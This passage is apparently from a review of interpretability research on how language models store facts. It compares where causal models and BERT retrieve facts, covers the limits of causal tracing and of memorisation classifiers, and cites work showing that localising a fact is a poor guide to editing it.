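By this measure, Qwen relies on its feed-forward blocks as much as the others do. Choe and colleagues explain that when one attention layer fails, the information can reach later layers by other routes, so this test understates the role of attention. Results also varied within model families. Early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large too, and in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 when they switched layers off. Causal models therefore seem to differ in where they retrieve facts, though the location found depends partly on the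 test.

Researchers cannot assume that this map applies to BERT. In a causal model, the last token of the subject is the first position with access to the whole name, so it is a natural place for the model to look up facts about the subject. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so every position has access to the whole name from the first layer.

### What internal evidence can confirm

When a model correctly names the capital of Uganda in a probe, causal tracing can show that the answer depended on the word "Uganda" and not only on the template. This is useful because BERT-large often gave similar answers whatever the subject was. But causal tracing cannot distinguish a stored fact from a guess based on the name, because both depend on the subject. Adding noise to "Jean Marais" would lower the probability of "French" whether the model has stored his native language or only associates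 "Jean" with France. Saynova and colleagues found that many of the answers researchers had traced in GPT2-xl probably rested on such hints.

The two stages that Haviv and colleagues found are better evidence of memory, but mainly for groups of answers rather than single ones. Classifiers built on those stages distinguished memorised idioms from the rest with 77% to 85% accuracy, so they would misjudge roughly one case in five. Even locating a fact correctly may be of limited practical use. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers where tracing places a fact were a poor guide to which layers to edit to change it.

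It is harder to confirm that a model lacks a fact than that it has one. Tracing needs a right answer whose probability can fall and recover, so it is almost no help when a model fails a probe. The 100 facts that Choe and colleagues traced were all ones the models already predicted correctly. A classifier on hidden states can be used to examine failures. If it separates right answers from wrong ones, that is some evidence that the probe missed something. If it doesn't, the fact may be absent, or the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.
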